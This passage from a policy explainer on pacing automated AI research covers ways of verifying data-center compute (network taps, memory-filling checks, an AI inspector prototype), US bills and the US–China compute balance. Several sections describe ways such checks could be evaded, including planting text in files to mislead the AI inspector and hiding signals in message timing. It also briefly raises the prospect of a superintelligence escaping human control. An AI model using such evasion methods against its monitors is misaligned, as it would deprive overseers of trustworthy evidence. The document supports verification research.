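3. Later, the inspector checks whether the recorded traffic fits the declaration. In the full system that Cankaya's draft proposes, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random and the developer enters the matching contents into the closed-off auditing clusters.

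Taps on the cables leaving a data center would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data center itself. Taps between the machines inside would cost an estimated 0.2–1.5%, even if they recorded only a sample of the traffic. For a $40 billion data center, that is less than $4 million for the taps on outgoing cables and $80 million to $600 million for the taps inside.

The extra money would let inspectors monitor training more closely. An inspector who watched the links over which chips exchange results could rule out hidden work that depends on those links. Inference is easier to monitor because a group of a few hundred chips can run a model mostly independently of the rest of the building. Taps around the group can therefore capture the prompts going in and the answers coming out.

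Connections between machines in the same rack are often hard to tap because they use copper cables, and a passive splitter can't copy the traffic on them. Cankaya expects a solution to take at least a year to reach manufacturing. Taps placed around a group of machines also miss any traffic that stays within the group. Messages can carry hidden information in their timing or delivery details, though a device that rewrites each message as it passes could remove much of it.

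Stock exchanges already use fast taps, and suitable parts are already sold, so the remaining work is largely engineering and security testing. Cankaya wants to start with a demonstration that covers only inference.

A related method checks whether a developer is keeping results in spare memory. The inspector fills all the memory with random data, then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. If the machine answers quickly and correctly, its memory had no room for anything else. Filling the working memory of a group of machines takes tens of minutes, and filling the disks takes hours. The engineering firm Amodo Design has run some initial experiments.

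### An AI system as the inspector

Many rules concern the purpose of the work, which a hash can't show. An AI inspector could read the developer's code or transcripts, report only whether they break a rule, and then erase its memory.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype AI inspector built at ARIA, a British research funding agency. The owner of the files commits to a hash of each one, which prevents changes during the audit. An outside party then sends questions to the inspector, which searches the files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". With four possible answers, each question reveals at most two bits of information, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits, far too few to reconstruct a model's weights.

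Rowstron tested the prototype on the code behind 21 published computer science papers. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes. Whenever Rowstron paired the code with the wrong paper, the system correctly reported a mismatch. With the right papers, it reported a few discrepancies that appeared to be real when a person checked. It also found that the software didn't yet have the limit on questions described in a draft of Rowstron's own paper.

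The answers to vaguer questions were less stable. Three questions were about the code alone, such as whether it was complete and good enough for real use. Changing the paper shouldn't have affected the answers to these, yet 18 of the 63 changed. A developer would reasonably object to a penalty based on such an unstable judgment.

The prototype also only imitated the secure hardware, and it sent material to a commercial AI model outside the protected system, so it shows that an AI inspector can be useful but not yet that the files would stay secret. A developer might also plant text in its files to mislead the inspector. Under Rowstron's design, the signed record would preserve evidence of this, but that would deter developers only if somebody might examine the record later. IFP expects a constant "cat-and-mouse game" and would look for agreement among several methods.

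### Telling research agents from customer service

Research agents and customers both use inference, and most of these methods can't distinguish between their uses. Re-running a sample shows that a particular model gave a particular answer, and a signed hash shows which software was running, but neither shows who wanted the answer or why.

Network taps can help because a customer's request has to enter the data center from outside and the reply has to leave it. If an inspector picks work the developer has labeled as customer service, the developer would have to produce the request and the reply in the auditing clusters, and the hashes of both should appear in the log from the taps at the edge. If they don't, the work probably stayed inside the company. The taps could also reveal that an agent had started training jobs, which customers' conversations wouldn't normally do.

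A research request sent through an outside account would pass this test, so a person or an AI system would still have to read the requests. Even then, a bank and an AI developer might use the same words to ask for help speeding up slow code, so the text might not show which of them sent the request.

Suppose that 1% of the conversations labeled customer service are really research, and an AI inspector flags 90% of those but also 5% of the genuine ones. Only about 15% of the flagged conversations would be research. With several thousand conversations, an auditor could notice that the inspector was flagging more than the expected 5%, but only if the auditor knew the false positive rate precisely. The auditor would then have to find out who owned the accounts and who paid for them, which is ordinary investigative work and much easier with a court's help.

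### Companies in one country and rival states

IFP thinks a country may be able to enforce limits on its own companies without any new technology, through the threat of legal action. Auditors could examine a company's logs and payments, interview the staff who started particular computing jobs, and promise to keep what they learned confidential. A company that lied to them would risk penalties much larger than the value of a few hidden experiments.

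The formula for random checks also gives a rough estimate of how likely staff are to expose a violation. If 50 employees know about a violation and each has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The 2% is invented, and colleagues don't decide independently. Legal protection could make each employee more likely to report. California's SB 53 already protects whistleblowers in some cases, and a federal bill introduced in 2025 would go further.

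*Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager 2025) distinguishes checking a system you control from checking one that someone else operates and claims is compliant. A domestic regulator is in between, because it doesn't run the data center but can order the company to open it to inspection, which a foreign government usually can't do. Employees would also take a far greater risk by reporting a violation to a rival state than to their own regulator.

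Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an international agreement can depend on whether the parties can verify it. In Cankaya's draft, each country would inspect the other's data centers. The draft is designed for the worst case, in which a government and all its companies cheat together while the inspecting side tries to steal their secrets, so it includes separate clusters from each side, guards, and sensors to detect hidden signals. Cankaya wants a system that countries can install in weeks or months, and thinks it will be acceptable only if it costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors.

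Even perfect checks would cover only the data centers that countries had declared. Cankaya treats hidden ones as a separate and largely political problem. IFP expects intelligence agencies to look for them, as they do under nuclear treaties, and to do much of the verification if countries want an agreement before the technology is ready. Without better technology, governments would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut data centers down. IFP warns that "pacing" AI could then amount to pausing it.

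### People, test clusters and prizes

IFP cites an optimistic count of barely 50 people worldwide working on technical AI verification, a field that has to cover everything from cable splitters to cryptography. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a May meeting on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes an earlier workshop on AI treaties with about 40 participants. These workshops show wider interest, but attending one is very different from working on the problem full time.

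Hardware is another bottleneck in developing verification equipment. An advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes tens of millions. IFP proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, lead a consortium with industry to set up shared test clusters, which engineers could use to build the equipment and then try to break it.

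IFP also proposes two kinds of prize. The simpler kind would pay anyone who solved a well-defined problem, such as speeding up zero-knowledge proofs or recognizing training even when the operator tampers with the readings. The more ambitious kind would give each team a cluster of roughly 700 H100-equivalents, drawing less than a megawatt. The teams would sign mock agreements about how to use their chips, and win money by cheating without getting caught or by proving that another team had cheated. Such a contest would provide realistic error rates, which are still scarce for whole systems.

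The last step would be a pilot data center where all the parts work together on the largest AI workloads at an acceptable cost. IFP expects the pilot to take several attempts. It doubts that any contest can match what a powerful state would do to evade a real treaty, so it wants US intelligence agencies to try to defeat the pilot before anyone relies on it.

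## How governance levers shift as research is automated

An inspector who catches a developer breaking a rule can do little unless someone has the power to enforce it. An AI company's own researchers used to hold much of the power to slow it down, because the company couldn't work without them. As agents take over research, more of that power goes to whoever controls the chips and decides what the newest models may do.

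### Levers that work through people

When researchers are scarce, they can change a company's behavior without any law. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few of these messages, Amodei says, the other companies become much more interested in those practices. This depends on companies competing hard for researchers.

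Staff can also refuse to work on something. Suppose half of the hypothetical developer's 2,000 researchers walk out, and that labor and experiments have equal weight with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Research slows by 29% if there are no agents, by 13% if agents already do as much work as the whole human staff, and by 1.2% if they do 20 times as much.

People and agents aren't yet interchangeable. People still choose the research directions, and the few who really understand a company's largest training run could probably delay it for a while by leaving. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while a simple METR model projects that agents will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Staff refusal may therefore be an effective lever for only a few more years.

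Visa policy also has less effect on AI progress once agents do most of the research. Admitting 100 foreign researchers would add 5% to the labor of a developer with a staff of 2,000 and no agents, but only about 0.2% if agents do 20 times as much work as the staff. Visas and hiring still matter a great deal for oversight, since very few people work on verifying what data centers compute.

Whistleblowing weakens as fewer people know what a company is doing. In the earlier example, there was a 64% chance that at least one of 50 employees who knew of a violation would expose it. If agents do most of the work and only five employees know, the chance falls to about 10%. Whistleblower law has also been a poor fit for AI risks. In 2024, AI company staff wrote in a letter quoted by The Hill that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them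 were not yet regulated. A legal cap on research compute would help because exceeding it would be the kind of illegal activity those protections focus on.

Know-how used to spread slowly, as researchers changed jobs or worked out what a rival had done. A research agent's weights contain much of that know-how, and a thief can copy them in hours. Protecting weights and controlling who may use a model therefore matter more than controlling where researchers work.

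Moving staff between projects also slows AI research less than it used to. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. How much this slows capabilities research depends largely on whether the agents and chips those staff were using move with them.

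### Who holds the new levers

| Lever | Who holds it now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of chips | Chipmakers, cloud companies, the Commerce Department | Chips already installed |
| Sites and power | States, local governments, utilities | Sites already running |
| Release of models to customers | Developers, and the Commerce Department through export controls | Use inside the company |
| Use of new models for research | Developers' executives | No US law caps it |
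| Division of compute | Developers' executives | Outsiders can't confirm it |
| Access for auditors | Mostly the developers | They can withdraw it |

The US government has already used its power over releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay GPT-5.6's full release and offer it in restricted tiers. Holding a model back from customers doesn't stop the developer's own agents from using it, and may free some chips for them.

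States may become more active in regulating data center sites and power. According to Parekh, governors who had campaigned on tougher data center rules won in November in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

The levers that give the most control over automated research are in the last three rows of the table, and a few executives hold them. When Anthropic dropped METR's check of its compute split, METR could not require the company to keep it. A government that wants these levers needs either the companies' consent or a new law.

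### Proposals and rules in December 2026

No US law caps any input to AI research at an American company. The main proposals and commitments differ a lot in what they would measure:

| Proposal | Input it would meter | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing letter, July | None | A request |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Training operations and spending, to decide who is covered | Bill in committee |
| IFP's plan, August | Compute and talent used for the riskiest automated research | Recommendations |
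| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | None, since it uses capability | Proposed law |
| White House accord, September | None | Voluntary |
| Amodei's principles, November | None, since they use waiting time and capability | Partly adopted by Anthropic |

The pacing letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asks for preparation and doesn't call for a change of pace now. Willison counts 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Some signatories are therefore senior enough to slow their own companies, but the letter says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

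IFP wants the government to encourage companies to move compute and talent out of the riskiest automated research once they cross a threshold, but it doesn't propose a number for any threshold. It assigns that kind of work to CAISI and asks Congress for at least $84 million a year to fund it, a minimum below what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in an average day last quarter.

IFP chose its 23 measures partly because they would be useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless. This makes them easier to support, but none of them would slow a developer by itself.

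**The FRONTIER Act**, a bipartisan House bill, would cover any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the strictest duties would fall on developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. These companies would have to hire a licensed verifier, who could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

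The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. Of the proposals already drafted as bills, this one gives the government the clearest power over research inside a company, but it is an emergency measure and couldn't hold progress to a steady pace.

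The definition of a frontier model in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could undermine the bill. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer operations than the 10^26 threshold, so an order might not apply to them even though the company was covered. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, while better algorithms keep reducing the operations that a given capability needs. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page shows no action since the House referred the bill to committee on July 23. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

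*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

Bernie Sanders' proposed superintelligence ban would cover systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Sanders' earlier *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would limit a physical input by stopping construction of new data centers until Congress passed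 AI safeguards.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord with President Trump on September 29. Each company must form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. There are no penalties for missing that date, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

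The auditors' job is to monitor model safety, and the announced schedule does not require them to count compute. But an auditor who already has access to a company could later start auditing its compute log with much less delay than a newcomer. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding.

Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block training runs as well as releases. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and companies would have to wait for a period before using new models for capabilities research.

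In September, Amodei suggested pacing frontier AI development by either limiting compute for capabilities research or blocking models that cross a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making models safer. But this option replaces compute, which an inspector can count, with a measure that depends on tests and judgment. OpenAI's leaders did not say who would enforce the limits they proposed on superintelligence.

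The proposals also conflict over state law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own requirements on catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports. Amodei wants any federal bill to be primarily "a floor rather than a ceiling". His position seems to leave states more room than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would let them regulate only outside the safety functions that a federal law covered.

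### Whether the US can slow down without losing to China

A US limit would have no direct effect on Chinese developers. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the US could safely adopt one anyway. The American lead in research is only a few months and could vanish overnight if China stole model weights or algorithms. But the lead in compute is about nine to one, which is about two years of growth at the recent rate, with the world's stock of chips tripling each year.

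Parrack estimates that a leading US developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because research doesn't parallelize perfectly. On these figures, the US developer could match the Chinese developer's pace with about 29% of its own research compute.

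That is almost exactly what the paced split in the earlier example would leave. The next table extends Parrack's figures to other caps, assuming that the Chinese rival keeps using 66% of its compute for capabilities research and that the US starts with IFP's estimated eight-month lead.

| US share for capabilities research | US research speed relative to China's | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|
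| 66% (no cap) | 1.9 | Grows |
| 20% | 1.03 | Grows very slowly |
| 15% | 0.89 | Lasts about six years |
| 5% | 0.51 | Lasts about 16 months |

A moderate cap looks feasible on these assumptions, but the 5% share in the AI Futures Project's August proposal would be hard to sustain without an agreement with China. Both conclusions depend on the gap between the two countries' companies staying about the same as it is now.

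Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its compute and the US can't. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 suggest this is a serious problem. China then had around 2.2 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI had 1.74 million. If China put half of its chips into one research project, it would have 1.1 million there, about as much as OpenAI would have if it used 66% of its compute for research. If OpenAI's research were capped at 20% of its compute, it would have less than a third as much as the Chinese project.

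Parrack says each US developer could match such a project with a small fraction of its compute, which is hard to reconcile with those figures unless the gap has widened a lot since. Parrack adds that the US would still have about 17 times as much compute as China left for deploying AI. But that is only true if American companies match the Chinese project once between them, and if five companies each matched it, the ratio would be 13. A better answer may be to let American companies pool some research too, though Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

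Export controls could also fail. If China's compute tripled relative to America's, a leading US developer's advantage would shrink from 3.5-fold to about 1.2-fold, and even a modest cap would put that developer behind. Most of these proposals therefore combine pacing with export controls. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment.

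Parrack's remaining worry is that the US loses its lead by accident. A cap on research compute is fairly easy to reverse, because a company can reassign the chips within days. Noticing the need in time is harder, since a Chinese developer could keep its best model secret. Parrack also argues that even at equal capability, America's larger supply of chips would let it run several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. Having more defenders would presumably help less against a much more capable model.

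Pacing could also slow developers less than it seems. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might avoid some of those setbacks. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how many setbacks a slower schedule would have prevented.

The July letter asks for an international effort, and the AI Futures Project's earlier plan also put international coordination before serious domestic regulation. Lifland and colleagues now think it may be good to start with domestic regulation. A country can pass its own law without other countries' agreement, and a later treaty would be easier to verify if companies were already keeping compute logs.

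### Objections to pacing as policy

**Companies shouldn't pace themselves.** Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way. Bank supervisors work alongside bank employees because the government requires it. Karpf expects that evaluators without that backing will either take jobs at the companies they inspect or be outmatched by better-paid staff. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

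The canceled compute check supports Gyges. However, METR has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, including that its July models had plausibly crossed one of its own warning thresholds. Evaluators can apparently publish embarrassing findings about a company that gives them access, but they can't make it slow down.

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic is giving up. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to The Straits Times, though one morning's trading doesn't prove much. Competitive pressure would be much stronger if a longer delay let a rival take the lead, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that no company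 can risk slowing down alone.

**The regulator could become too powerful.** Parekh describes Amodei's proposed power to block training runs as close to a license to train, which the government could refuse even without an imminent risk. Officials could use it to favor one company or punish another. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. The FRONTIER Act has stronger safeguards, because its orders expire, the Secretary has to justify them at a hearing, and a federal court reviews them. In exchange, the government can act only in an emergency.

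The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework with mandatory testing by CAISI before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and developers could release it anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. Such a rule would constrain developers only if CAISI had enough staff to test every new model on time.

Leaving companies alone could also concentrate power. IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models a leading company uses internally and those available to everyone else. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* observes that soldiers and civil servants limit what a president can do, because their values and interests often differ from the president's. AI subordinates could remove that limit, and the same reasoning applies to a chief executive whose researchers are mostly AI agents.

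**The benefits lost to a delay may outweigh the reduction in risk.** Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a delay could mean many more deaths. To use invented numbers, suppose stronger AI would save ten million lives a year and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. A one-year delay would then save lives on average if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.125 percentage points. It is harder to tell whether a year's delay would reduce the risk at all. Amodei says a delay would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behavior that safety researchers needed to study, but that today's models are a "gold mine" for such research.

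Supporters of pacing also point out that a limit on research leaves existing models in use. If the developer used its research chips to serve customers instead, more people might benefit from AI in the short run, though this wouldn't help a patient whose cure depends on a model nobody has built yet.

**Metering is too weak.** If a superintelligence could escape human control, slowing its development may only postpone the disaster. Brakel (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*, wants governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement now, and to keep the limits until researchers have made it safe. Brakel also wants binding oversight and no protection from liability. Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

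Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) is open to a temporary pause, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban by the US alone.

A halt is easier to enforce than a cap in one way, because any large training run is a violation and inspectors don't have to decide whether a developer has used 19% or 26% of its compute for research. But if companies could still serve customers during a halt, they would keep most of their chips running, and inspectors would still have to tell research agents from ordinary users.
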